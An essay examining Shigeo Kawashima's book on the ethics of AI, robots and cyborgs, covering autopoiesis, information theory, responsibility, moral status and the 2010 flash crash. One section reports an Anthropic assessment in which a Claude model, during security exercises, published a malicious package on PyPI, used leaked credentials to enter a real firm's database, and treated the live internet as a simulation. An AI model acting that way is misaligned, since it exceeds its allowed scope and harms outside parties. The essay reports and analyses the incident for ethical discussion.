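# Shigeo Kawashima's book on the ethics of AI, robots and cyborgs

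## The book and the theory behind it

*Mirai gijutsu no rinri* ("The Ethics of Future Technology") is a book by the Japanese information scholar Shigeo Kawashima, published by Keiso Shobo in 2020. Its subtitle lists artificial intelligence, robots and cyborgs, which are hybrids of organism and machine. Kawashima approaches all three from a theory of living systems, which holds that living things continually produce themselves, whereas machines are produced by something else and produce things other than themselves. He draws on that difference to reach conclusions about who can bear responsibility, whom an automated society excludes, and what happens when bodies merge with machines.

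Kawashima is an associate professor at Aoyama Gakuin University who works on media and information ethics, according to the publisher's notice for his later book *生成AI社会* ("Generative AI Society", 2024). He took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo, where Toru Nishigaki and his laboratory had been building a theory of information, called fundamental informatics, since the early 2000s. He and Nishigaki wrote a popular book on AI ethics in 2019. Kawashima was still working from this theory in a May 2025 conference talk, *Organizing the Concept of Agents Based on Multiple Levels of Observation*.

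The book seems to have grown out of a research grant that ran from 2017 to 2019. In his 2020 report on the grant, *Theoretical and empirical research on ethical problems of artificial intelligence, robots and cyborgs*, Kawashima describes theoretical work, an analysis of newspaper articles and two nationwide postal surveys. He also promises an academic book on the results within fiscal 2020. He gives no title, but the subject and date fit this book. In February 2020 he had already used the title *Mirai gijutsu no rinri* for an essay in the journal *Gendai shisō*.

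Keiso Shobo offers free samples from the openings of three parts of the book: the introduction, *求められる先端技術の倫理* ("The Ethics That Advanced Technology Calls For"); chapter 2, *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* ("Between the Sameness and the Difference of Humans and Machines"); and chapter 4, *〈社会─技術〉システムおよび人間という自律的・他律的二重体* ("The Society-Technology System, and the Human Being as an Autonomous and Heteronomous Double"). Readers who want the full theory need Kawashima's papers and, above all, Nishigaki's work.

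### Ethics as the forming of an order

Early in the introduction, after a short history of the words "AI", "robot" and "cyborg", Kawashima describes how much people depend on technology. Tap water depends on pipes under the street, and electric light depends on power stations, substations and cables. If these systems stopped, people would immediately be thrown into confusion. He also treats technology as a medium between people who communicate and, because it extends their senses and bodies, between people and the world. A change in technology therefore changes how people deal with one another. He does not consider technology neutral, because developers and the wider society shape it and it influences society in turn.

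People who live inside such a network can neither reject nor approve of technology wholesale. Kawashima writes that they have to say yes and no to it at the same time, and that they need an ethics of technology to do so.

Kawashima draws his idea of ethics from the words for it, rather than treating ethics as a list of things one must not do. The Greek *ethos* means habit. The Japanese word for ethics, *rinri*, joins a character for companions and order to a character for reason or the path a thing follows, a reading he takes from the philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji. For him, thinking about ethics therefore means thinking hard about an order and a way to go, and continuing to ask how to form that order. Nishigaki had taken a related approach in *The ethics in Japanese information society* (2006), describing ethics in relation to a community instead of a coherent individual self.

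This suits a subject in which the questions keep changing. Before there were drugs to suppress the immune system, nobody had to decide whether one person's organ may be given to another. But the definition gives no standard for telling a good order from a bad one, such as a caste system. Kawashima cites one possible standard, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's rule that one should act to increase the number of choices. He does not present extra choices as purely good, however, because each one leaves people with a judgement they did not have to make before.

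### Feedback, and the observer outside

Von Foerster belongs to the second generation of cybernetics. The first grew out of the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on improving anti-aircraft guns, whose wartime accuracy was very poor, as Hideo Kawamoto recounts in *ウィーナーの夢* ("Wiener's Dream"). Wiener developed this work into a general science of control and communication, which he named cybernetics. Its central idea was feedback.

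A thermostat is the usual example. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room cools to 18. A piece of metal bends with the temperature and opens a valve, and the heating warms the room. As the temperature nears 20, the metal bends back and shuts the valve. The device's last action warmed the room, and the warmer room causes its next action. In chapter 2 Kawashima compares this to the human body, which stays near 36 degrees in freezing air or 40-degree heat by adjusting blood flow and muscle activity. A hand reaching for a cup works the same way, since the eye tracks the remaining distance and the arm reduces it. So does a gun that corrects its aim by the distance to the target.

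If feedback is all that matters, some odd conclusions follow. The cybernetician William Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device of four boxes that returned to balance after a disturbance. He described the device as living and the way it regained balance as thought. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs. Kawashima remarks that by Ashby's reasoning, today's refrigerators and air conditioners also live and think. He argues that a comparison of bodies and machines limited to shared features such as feedback will find no difference between them.

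The thermostat example assumes that somebody chose 20 degrees and that an observer can see the room, the device and the target all at once. In *The Range of Fundamental Informatics* (*基礎情報学の射程*), Nishigaki uses this observer to distinguish the two generations of cybernetics. Wiener's models assume an absolute observer who stands outside the system. In the 1970s von Foerster, at the University of Illinois, proposed a "second-order" cybernetics that includes the observer in the model. Nishigaki prefers it because every living thing perceives its surroundings in its own way, finds some of them significant and acts on that. Species and individuals differ in how they do this, and none can step outside the world it has constructed to check it against reality.

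### Self-production

Around the same time, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what makes a living thing a unit. Their answer was autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components. These components continually regenerate the network through their interactions, and they mark it off from its surroundings as a distinct thing in space.

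A cell shows how this works. Nutrients enter through the membrane, and enzymes inside the cell turn them into new molecules, including the fats and proteins that make up the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. When enzymes wear out, the cell builds new ones through the same reactions. The cell therefore mostly makes the parts that carry out its own production. If the membrane bursts permanently, the molecules drift apart, the reactions stop, and the cell no longer exists.

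A car factory takes in steel and glass and produces cars. The cars do not rebuild the presses or repair the roof, and when a press wears out, the company buys a new one from another firm. The factory can close for a month and still be a factory. Such a system is allopoietic ("other-making"), meaning that something else made it and it produces something other than itself.

Maturana and Varela called living things "autopoietic machines". Their distinction depends on how a thing is organised, not on whether it is made of flesh or metal. Kawashima uses "machine" in the ordinary sense, for artefacts, and states in a note to a table in chapter 2 that no example of a machine with autopoiesis exists. This is a weaker claim than saying that none could ever exist. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence* (2016), he likewise limits his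 claim to the AI boom of the time, classing its AI as allopoietic because its outputs must fit purposes set by humans.

Writers in this tradition also call living systems "closed". In *Close-and-Open* (2015), Daisuke Harashima describes them as open to material but closed to information. A cell takes in sugar, for example, but what the sugar means for the cell and how the cell responds depend on the cell's own organisation.

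The literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media scholar Mark Hansen named this family of theories neocybernetics. Nishigaki includes in it von Foerster's work, autopoiesis, Ernst von Glasersfeld's psychology of how children construct their knowledge, and the sociology of Niklas Luhmann, for whom society consists of communications. Since 2009 Nishigaki has also included his own theory.

Theorists of autopoiesis disagree about how widely the concept applies. According to Nishigaki, Maturana wanted to apply it to social systems, while Varela limited it to cells and other biological systems and proposed a wider class, "autonomous systems", to include societies. Kawashima extends autopoiesis to society in chapter 4, which puts him at odds with Varela, one of the concept's two founders. An argument about cells does not automatically apply to economies or courts of law.

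### Information as meaning for a living thing

Nishigaki's own contribution starts with the muddled answers graduate students gave when he asked them what information is and how to measure its amount. He then asks whether people contradict themselves when they say they got little information out of a thick book.

It would be one if information were only what the engineer Claude Shannon measured in the 1940s. In Shannon's theory a message of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever the toss decides. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, because he wanted to know how efficiently a channel can carry signs. Following Nishigaki, Kawashima argues that the problem arose later, when "information" came to mean both this measure and the things that matter to an organism's survival. Confusing the two made it natural to see organisms and machines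 alike as converters that take in information and put out information. Kawashima finds the same habit in the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *情報圏の構築に向けた複数のアプローチ* (2021), his commentary for the Japanese edition of Floridi's *Information*, he presents neocybernetics as another approach alongside Floridi's theory. Wataru Hashimoto's *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics* (2011) likewise ties the older notion of information to the older cybernetics.

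Nishigaki instead defines information as whatever produces meaning for a living thing. "Meaning" here is broader than a dictionary definition and amounts to value. When an organism chooses among several actions and the chosen one proves useful, that choice enters its stock of meanings and guides the next one. Meaning therefore arises after the fact, from staying alive, and nobody can supply it from outside.

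He then follows one piece of information through three forms. Someone reads a novel, and it changes the patterns of activity in her brain in a way that depends on her memories, so the same page would change another reader differently. Nishigaki calls this inner change life information. When she puts her impression into words that other people can share, it becomes social information. When she emails those words to a friend, they are mechanical information while the message travels, because software and cables handle the characters by rules unrelated to their meaning. Shannon's theory applies only to mechanical information.

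All mechanical information is also social information, and all social information is also life information, because each later form only adds an aspect to the earlier one. Nishigaki calls it a complete misunderstanding to think that what is on the internet has no living meaning for people. The meaning is latent and returns when a person observes and interprets the result, as Kawashima explains in chapter 4. His example is a person talking on the phone while walking. The handset switches from one base station to the next through communication between machines, and the conversation continues.

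It follows that, strictly speaking, no one ever transmits a meaning to anyone else. The listener receives the signs intact but makes sense of them with her own concepts. Nishigaki allows that the engineer's picture looks right in some settings, such as a quiz show where the host reads out the correct answer, because everybody there already shares the scheme the answer fits into. In other settings he speaks only of a quasi-transmission, which succeeds if the communication continues.

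Tying information to living things is partly a decision about how to use a word, and an engineer who prefers Shannon's usage is not mistaken. The substantial claim is that meaning arises only in systems that have to maintain themselves. If so, a device that does not maintain itself only handles signs. The argument therefore depends mainly on autopoiesis, and the definition of information adds little support.

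### Living autonomy, machine autonomy, heteronomy

The same holds for autonomy, the concept on which the ethics will depend. In *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, Nishigaki asks who should answer for an AI's wrong diagnosis and turns immediately to what autonomy is. Kawashima found during his grant work that writers used the word in many senses without distinguishing them. He held a series of study meetings on the problem and edited a volume from them in 2019. In the chapter 2 table, where a circle means yes and a cross means no, he gives both humans and machines a triangle for autonomy because they have it in different senses.

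Living autonomy is the self-governance of a system that produces itself and so sets its own way of working. Nishigaki adds that an outside observer can't strictly predict what such a system will do. According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review of his 2018 book *AI genron*, Nishigaki also argues that a living thing changes its rules of operation as it adapts, and that the rule for changing them may itself change, in ways that no outsider can observe.

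Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which the rules come from outside. Someone who knows the rules and the input can in principle work out the output. Nishigaki classes all machines as heteronomous.

Machine autonomy is a device's ability to operate without moment-to-moment human direction. It comes in degrees, and in chapter 4 Kawashima writes that individual pieces of software have only this kind of autonomy, sometimes at a low level. A device with machine autonomy can still be heteronomous. A thermostat, for example, runs all winter without anyone touching it, but other people chose its design and the temperature it keeps. Kawashima can therefore grant machines some autonomy without necessarily contradicting Nishigaki, who denies that they have any.

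Nishigaki's definition conflates who sets a system's rules with whether an outsider can predict the result, though a system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A box that flashes red or green according to the decay of a radioactive atom is unpredictable even in principle, yet it sets no rules for itself. Unpredictability alone therefore can't make a system autonomous in the way living things are. The origin of the rules is a better test, but it is harder to apply because every organism has a history of outside influence, and one has to decide which of its rules count as its own.

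## Machine autonomy, responsibility and moral status

In a table in chapter 2 of his book, Kawashima compares machines with people on seven features and finds them alike on five.

| Feature | Humans | Machines | His example of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | yes | yes | computer |
| Homeostasis (keeping a steady state) | yes | yes | refrigerator, air conditioner |
| Self-replication | yes | yes | a computer's mirroring and backup |
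| Learning | yes | yes | spam filter |
| Working of neurons | yes | yes | neural network |
| Autonomy | in one sense | in another sense | none given |
| Autopoiesis | yes | no | none exists |

Each of the five similarities rests on a minimal description of the feature. Computers reason, for example, because the theorists behind them turned logical thought into operations on zeros and ones. If learning means remembering what the teacher said and giving the right answer, a program learns too. Engineers give it many pictures labelled "dog", and it extracts what they have in common and can then sort new pictures. Kawashima remarks that if learning were the mark of a human being, even a spam filter would be human. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that weights its inputs and outputs a 0 or a 1. Engineers later stacked such units in many layers to create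 deep learning.

Self-replication looks like the weakest of the five. Kawashima compares a cell that copies its DNA before dividing with a computer that copies its files. But a dividing cell makes a second cell, including the machinery for the next round of copying, whereas a backup only puts data on a factory-made disk and doesn't produce a second computer. The two processes match only if one looks at the data alone, which Kawashima thinks people learned to do from the word "information".

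Kawashima traces the wish for artificial minds back to the Greek myth of Talos, an automaton made by the god Hephaestus, and to the golem of Jewish folklore, a figure of clay or wood brought to life by letters. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics and computer science gave this wish a theoretical basis. They studied information instead of matter and energy, so it no longer mattered whether a thing was made of silicon, paper or flesh, as long as it carried out the right processing. Such a description leaves out autopoiesis, which concerns how a thing gets its material parts. A system's inputs, outputs and rules can be described in the same way whether it built itself or was made in a factory.

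Kawashima traces two well-known forecasts to this habit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth in the speed of computer chips to predict that one computer would match a human brain by 2029, and that a machine costing about $1,000 would match the brains of all humanity by 2045. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which run at about two billion cycles a second, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. He argued that an AI equal to humans would improve itself until it became a superintelligence, which people would struggle to control. On Kawashima's reading, both men place the brain and the computer on a single scale, so the only question left is when the computer will overtake the brain. He expects similar forecasts to recur even if the present ones go out of fashion.

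That does not refute the forecasts, though it may explain why they appeal to people. Kawashima is right to distrust clock speed as a measure of intelligence. Still, different kinds of things can be compared on one scale. A crane can lift more than a person, though it has no muscles. Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine could outperform people at the tasks that give them control over their surroundings. A machine might do that without ever producing any of its own parts.

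### Why responsibility should need self-production

The difference in autopoiesis matters more for responsibility. The argument of Kawashima's 2016 paper comes to this:

1. Only a system that produces itself can meet the requirements for bearing responsibility.
2. The AI of the current boom does not produce itself, and it must give outputs that fit purposes humans have set.
3. It is therefore difficult to hold the AI itself responsible, and the ethics of such AI reduces to ethics at the human level.

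Self-production can't be enough for responsibility, because bacteria, oak trees and newborn babies all produce themselves and nobody blames them for anything. At most, it is necessary for responsibility, and what it contributes still needs to be explained.

Kawashima's framework of living autonomy suggests that a self-producing system is the origin of its own actions. Machines are not self-producing, so their actions originate with the people who made or used them.

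A rival view, common in philosophy, bases responsibility on responsiveness to reasons. A person is responsible for an action if she can recognise the reasons for and against it and adjust what she does accordingly. This view fits ordinary cases well. For example, a sleepwalker who breaks a window is not to blame, but she would be if she were awake. Her cells renew themselves in the same way whether she is asleep or awake, so self-production can't explain the difference.

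A defender of Kawashima could reply that a reason has to matter to the one who has it. If things matter only to beings that must keep themselves going, as Nishigaki's account of meaning implies, then a machine can produce the right words about reasons without having any. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a manual, makes a similar point about understanding. This reply is probably the best argument for the self-production requirement, but it disqualifies the machine because it has nothing at stake. The defender would still have to show that only something that produces its own components can have something at stake.

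Lawyers have argued for decades about properties that AI is said to lack. In a March 2026 poster on legal personhood for AI, Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN summarises Lawrence Solum's 1992 reply to opponents who said that AI lacks a soul, consciousness, intentions, feelings, a sense of good and evil, or free will. Solum answered that if an AI behaved as though it had these things, the opponents would have no concrete grounds for denying that it did. This reply doesn't work against autopoiesis, because anyone can check whether a data centre makes its own processors. But making one's own parts has no obvious bearing on guilt, unlike the properties Solum discussed.

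Companies are a harder case for Kawashima. Courts punish them even though, as Solum also pointed out, they feel no pain. Kawashima distinguishes AI from both natural persons and "juridical persons" such as companies. He can do so because he counts social systems as autopoietic, an extension of the concept that Varela rejected. If Varela was right, companies do not produce themselves in the required sense, yet people still hold them responsible, so the requirement fails for companies.

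In *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, the law professor Takehiro Ohya (2023) imagines a driver who hits three pedestrians on a pavement because braking suddenly would have hurt him. People would call this a bad choice and blame him. Ohya asks whether, if a self-driving car did something similar to protect its passenger, that would be the AI's choice or act at all. This is a smaller question than who is responsible, and one can investigate it by looking at how the car selects among options, without first settling what it is made of or who made it.

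Floridi draws a different distinction, between moral responsibility, which requires intentions and awareness, and accountability for the good or evil that one brings about. In his example, a search-and-rescue dog treats the search as a game and bears no moral responsibility for saving anyone. He still considers it an accountable moral agent because it plays a leading part in something that matters morally. He applies the same idea to artificial agents and calls the result a morality without a mind. Floridi agrees with Kawashima that present machines bear no moral responsibility, but he adds a reason to assess and correct the machine's own conduct, and not only human conduct.

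### Purposes that humans set

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described behaviour that casts some doubt on the second premise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each time, the task was to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. They also did not state which systems were in bounds.

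In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 worked out that its target would install a software package that did not yet exist. It searched for phone numbers and cryptocurrency to register an account, found a disposable email service instead, and published a malicious package under the expected name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security firm's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

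Anthropic tested how far evidence could change this. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had said so about roughly 1% during the run. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the package plan, adding signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model noted that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in around 45% of replays with or without them. The model stopped uploading by the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of replays.

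Anthropic found that the model had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way while pursuing its assigned task. It found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between models and no attempt to escape oversight. On a narrow reading, the incidents support Kawashima, because humans set the purpose and the model did not replace it with its own.

However, his phrase about outputs that "must" fit human purposes could be either a description of what machines do or a standard by which people judge them. If it is a description, the incidents are counterexamples, since nobody at Anthropic wanted a break-in at a security firm. If it is a standard, the break-ins count as malfunctions and the premise still holds. The second reading seems more charitable, but it makes the premise much less reassuring, because a standard does not prevent malfunctions, and a goal set by people can leave the choice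 of means almost entirely to the machine.

The replays are also relevant to the rival account of responsibility, because they measure, rather crudely, how a system responds to reasons. It stopped for an explicit statement but not for strong evidence. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, and in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. Someone who bases responsibility on responsiveness to reasons can say that such a system responds to them partially and unreliably, and that a later model might do better. Kawashima's criterion gives the same verdict whatever the experiments find. This makes it stable, but it also means he cannot use evidence that most people would consider relevant to blame.

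His position on who should answer for the damage holds up better. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and people failed to isolate them. Yet its investigators could not find a single root cause in training for the biased reasoning, and nothing in its tests before release had indicated misbehaviour this severe. Some of the harm may therefore not result from anyone's clear negligence. Kawashima deals with such cases in *Collective responsibility under AI network* (2019). He opposes a proposal introduced in the European Parliament to create "electronic persons", because it gives personality to something that is not autopoietic. He wants any person or organisation that is clearly at fault to bear the responsibility, partly so that developers and users do not grow careless. Where nobody is clearly at fault, he proposes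 a system of collective responsibility that compensates the victims, so that people do not turn against developing or using AI.

This danger does not require a machine that produces itself. Kawashima gives an earlier example in chapter 4. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that were each selling to protect their own funds triggered more selling by one another, and the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9% within minutes. He describes each program as allopoietic, meaning that it does not produce itself, though he credits their combined activity with autonomy at the level of society. Autopoiesis may help to decide whom to blame, but it does not show which machines are safe, so the difference between brains and computers does not resolve Bostrom's worry about control.

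### Whether anyone can wrong a machine

Whether a being is a moral agent, responsible for its actions, is a separate question from whether it is a moral patient, which others can wrong. Immanuel Kant based both on free will, but applied ethicists have separated them, as Naomi Nemura shows in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?"). Small children and people who have lost the capacity to decide are moral patients but not moral agents. In 2004 a Japanese government council held that a human embryo is not a person in law but deserves special respect as the beginning of a human life. The 2016 argument about responsibility therefore does not settle whether machines have moral standing.

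In Kawashima's wider theory, meaning arises only for things that have to maintain themselves. It would follow that nothing can go well or badly for a machine, and that nobody can wrong it. But a bacterium also maintains itself, and few people think that killing one wrongs it. To exclude bacteria, the theory would need a further condition, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain that Peter Singer uses to include animals. Moral status would then depend on that capacity, and whether it requires a self-producing body is an open question that the definition of autopoiesis does not answer.

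Floridi grants moral worth to far more things than Singer does. For him, anything describable as a cluster of data is an informational entity, and every such entity has some moral worth of its own. He thinks people owe each one at least minimal respect, which means recognising it and caring about it for more than their own advantage. They should judge an action by whether it enriches or impoverishes the "infosphere", the whole environment of such entities. Floridi considers bioethics and environmental ethics biased because they favour living things.

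Kawashima also directs his complaint about the word "information" at this view, though he concedes in a note that Floridi does not think computers can handle meaningful information. The two men therefore agree about much of what computers do but disagree about whether moral worth depends on meaning, and pointing out that a word is ambiguous won't settle that. A more practical difficulty is that Floridi gives moral standing to spam, the spam filter and the person reading the mail. When their interests conflict, somebody has to rank them, which again raises the question of what makes one entity count for more than another.

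Nemura rejects the search for a fixed criterion. Nemura draws on critical posthumanism, which treats the human subject as a product of its relations with machines and other living things, and argues that moral agents and patients take shape in particular situations, through the interaction of organisms and non-organisms, rather than existing in advance. The philosopher Nobutsugu Kanzaki had made the related point that, historically, practical problems came before criteria. Thinkers extended moral concern to ecosystems when environmental destruction became serious, and to animals when their suffering troubled people. Kanzaki saw no such problem yet with robots, but Nemura, who defines robots by their ability to communicate with people, thinks one is already emerging.

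This leads to an objection against Nishigaki that applies equally to Kawashima. Nishigaki had criticised Floridi for unconsciously taking a God's-eye view, since some human being must decide how to divide the world into informational objects. Nemura replies that a theorist who uses autopoiesis to divide organisms sharply from machines takes the same view. The objection is serious because including the observer is central to second-order cybernetics. The boundary still exists, though, since cells build their own enzymes and servers do not build their own chips, whatever anyone's interests are. But the decision to treat this difference as morally decisive does depend on an observer's interests, and Nemura is right to ask for a justification.

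Nemura's alternative has its own problem. If moral standing comes from interaction, a company could presumably create moral patients by making its products charming, and a person whom everyone ignores might have a weaker claim than a popular toy. Nemura proposes only provisional boundaries, which people keep revising as they study how humans and robots actually interact. This guards against dogma, but people still need a reason to think a revised boundary is better than the old one.

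### Affection for robots

Kawashima knows that people will treat machines as more than machines. In the 2016 paper, he observes that they often personify non-living things and feel particular affection for those modelled on living ones. His book places this tendency in a history of religious feeling. He writes that in the West the power to create life belongs to God, so a human who tries to create it trespasses and meets disaster, as in *Frankenstein*. In Japan, people are thought to have arisen along with mountains, waterfalls and animals, rather than to have been made by a god. Spirit may dwell in any of them, and building a lifelike machine only rearranges a nature to which the builder also belongs. This outlook, which writers call techno-animism, explains why the public loved the comic-book robot Astro Boy and bought Sony's robot dog AIBO.

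The contrast is too neat, and a handful of stories can't show how whole populations feel about machines. Kawashima himself mentions Pygmalion, the Greek sculptor who fell in love with his statue and came to no harm after a god brought it to life at his wish. He does acknowledge that both traditions share a longing for artificial life, and that the main lines of AI technology came from the West.

Kawashima says that if too many people become too attached to AI, society will have to deal with it, but people must still remember that the AI is an allopoietic machine, different from both a natural and a juridical person. For comparison, a law against damaging graves protects mourners, and people can support it without believing that a headstone suffers. By the same reasoning, a society might restrict how a company shuts down a companion robot, for the sake of the people who live with it.

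Nemura would say that such a rule already begins to make the robot a moral patient. But Nemura also describes a kind of regard that does not depend on fondness. In the animated film *Innocence* (2004), a character rebukes a rescued girl for not having considered what would become of the dolls that had received human souls. Nemura reads the scene as showing respect for something alien rather than sympathy for something similar. Kawashima's warning about personification does not apply to this kind of respect, because it does not depend on seeing the doll as a person.

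### Kawashima after generative AI

Kawashima seems to have kept the foundation of his argument since 2016, although fluent chatbots have made personification much easier. His *"Human Orientation" in an AI society* (2019) used the difference between humans and machines as the ethical basis for a human-oriented society. His 2024 book on generative AI has a chapter on their "essential difference", according to the publisher's notice. The notice also lists the troubles that prompted the book, among them chatbots that repeat discriminatory remarks, hiring systems that favour men, the use of artists' work without permission, and the electricity and water that AI consumes. These are mostly wrongs that people do to other people through machines, which fits his earlier conclusion that the ethics of AI is ethics among humans. The book's attention to creativity is new, and its subtitle calls for a move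 from disorderly to ethical creativity.

Kawashima concedes more in his May 2025 talk, where he accepts that people and AI agents can be viewed symmetrically. But he adds a more fundamental level of observation, how a system's insides come into being, and says they remain asymmetrical at that level. This sets him apart from engineers who want a clearer vocabulary. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, places systems on a spectrum of environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and coherence over time. A person and a program could in principle score the same on all of these.

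The two-level picture is more accurate than a flat denial that machines act, and it lets Kawashima grant much of what Nemura observes about interaction. But it leaves open which level should decide blame or moral standing. Someone whose database an AI agent has broken into, for example, deals with that agent at the level of what it does. Kawashima gives a practical answer, that developing such agents and bringing them into society is a problem for human society, and that people must impose effective discipline on it.

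## People as both autonomous and governed from outside

People can impose discipline on machines only through society, and chapter 4 of Kawashima's book explains why no individual can simply steer a society. Kawashima builds on Luhmann's view that society consists of communications. For example, a question leads to an answer or an invoice to a payment, and the chain lasts as long as another communication follows. Because communications produce more communications, Kawashima considers social systems autopoietic.

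His example is the till in a convenience store. It makes no difference which clerk is working, as long as customers can pay. A machine can do the job too, if it can record whatever the payment depends on. The economy continues as long as one payment follows another, and people and machines only supply the material for these payments.

In *構造的カップリングとセカンド・オーダーの観察* ("Structural Coupling and Second-Order Observation"), Saburo Akahori explains that in this theory the individual and society are each other's environment, so people are still not parts of society. Each can disturb the other, but they do not exchange inputs and outputs. For example, a clerk's anger at a customer does not affect the sale unless she shows it. *人間と社会システム* ("Human Beings and Social Systems", 2016) points out that Luhmann does not treat a human being as a single system, because several autopoietic systems are involved in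 each person.

Nobody fully controls a social system, even one as small as a conversation. If one person talks without pause and seems to be in control, the other can still get up and leave. Kawashima's larger example is the deflationary spiral, in which falling prices reduce company profits and falling profits push prices down further.

### One person, two descriptions

Kawashima says that, for a social system, people and machines are both allopoietic. Taken alone, this contradicts his table in chapter 2, where autopoiesis is the one feature that humans have and machines lack. He suggests a solution in the title of chapter 4, where he calls the human being an "autonomous and heteronomous double". A person is autonomous when an observer considers her as a living mind, and heteronomous when the observer considers the social system she contributes to.

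Nishigaki had already built a model of this kind, which he illustrates with a company meeting. Each employee can think whatever she likes, and her thoughts follow from her earlier ones. Her remarks, however, are material for the company's own chain of communications. Colleagues respond to useful remarks on the topic, which go into the minutes. They ignore irrelevant ones, and the company eventually excludes an employee who keeps making them. An observer at the company's level therefore sees her working within limits that come from outside, much as a machine does. She usually doesn't notice these limits, because to her they are the conditions of work. In the long run, what employees say also changes the company's direction.

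Nishigaki words this more carefully than Kawashima. He writes that, from the company's level, the employee works *as if* she were heteronomous, which is all Kawashima's argument needs. Kawashima's term "allopoietic" suggests that she does not produce herself, which can't be literally true at any level because her cells keep renewing themselves.

The result also depends on where the observer starts. Hashimoto notes that autopoiesis requires no hierarchy between systems and that observers construct one. An observer could start from the employee and treat the company as part of her surroundings, so nobody can cite the hierarchy as a fact of nature that puts the company above her. The company still constrains her, because she loses her salary if she loses her job, however anyone describes the relationship.

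A self-service till has no inside from which it could be seen as autonomous in the way living things are. Kawashima therefore argues that AI is built into society but not into human psychology. This is plausible if "built into" means being a component, because in this theory thoughts come only from other thoughts. But an AI could stay outside the mind in this sense and still do a great deal to shape it. Nishigaki himself writes that devices now act on people's bodies without passing through consciousness. In *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, Koering (2023) reports a related worry from the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff, that people get caught up in the distinctions an algorithm implies and stop making their own.

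### The crash of 6 May 2010

Kawashima uses the term "society-technology system" for a social system whose communications run through computers. His examples include electronic payments, remote lessons, online pile-ons against individuals, and the works fans create together around the virtual singer Hatsune Miku. Developers can write any program they like, but people won't use it unless it works with other people's programs, so he calls technological development a collective act.

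He also considers such systems autonomous, so the term now applies to something that is neither an organism nor a device. In his introduction to *AI時代の「自律性」* ("'Autonomy' in the Age of AI"), the 2019 volume from his study meetings, he proposes neocybernetics as a starting point for distinguishing the kinds of autonomy.

He writes that the most famous case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when programs protecting their own funds brought the Dow Jones average down by more than 9% within minutes.

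That figure needs correcting, because it fits the whole day's loss at the lowest point, and only somewhat more than half of that loss happened within minutes. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that markets had been falling all day and then lost a further 5% or more within a few minutes. The regulators' final report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), puts the sudden fall at 5–6%, after an earlier loss of over 4%. A 4% fall followed by a 5.5% fall leaves an index about 9.3% down (0.96 × 0.945 ≈ 0.907). The two losses are easy to confuse. For example, *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, has the Dow down about 9% "for the day" in a sentence that begins "Within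 a few minutes".

People also play a larger part in the inquiry's account of the causes. Worry about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

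High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, probably bought the first batch and soon began to resell contracts. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm sold faster because it tied its sales to volume. This feedback, unlike a thermostat's, pushed the price further and further from its starting point.

By 2:45 the high-frequency programs were largely trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had before. The price dropped another 1.7%. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

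Many individual shares did worse after that. Trading systems had paused automatically so that people could assess the risk, and many firms then withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers left, some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

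All this supports Kawashima's main point, that simple programs can together act faster than people can react. It fits less well with his account of programs selling in turn to protect their funds, because a company chose the algorithm that set off the sharpest selling, and part of the later damage came after machines had stopped and people had taken over. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, went further and denied that the cause was systemic, blaming one ill-timed trade that "could have happened to anyone". But much of the damage from that trade came from other programs' reactions to it, and such reactions make a problem systemic.

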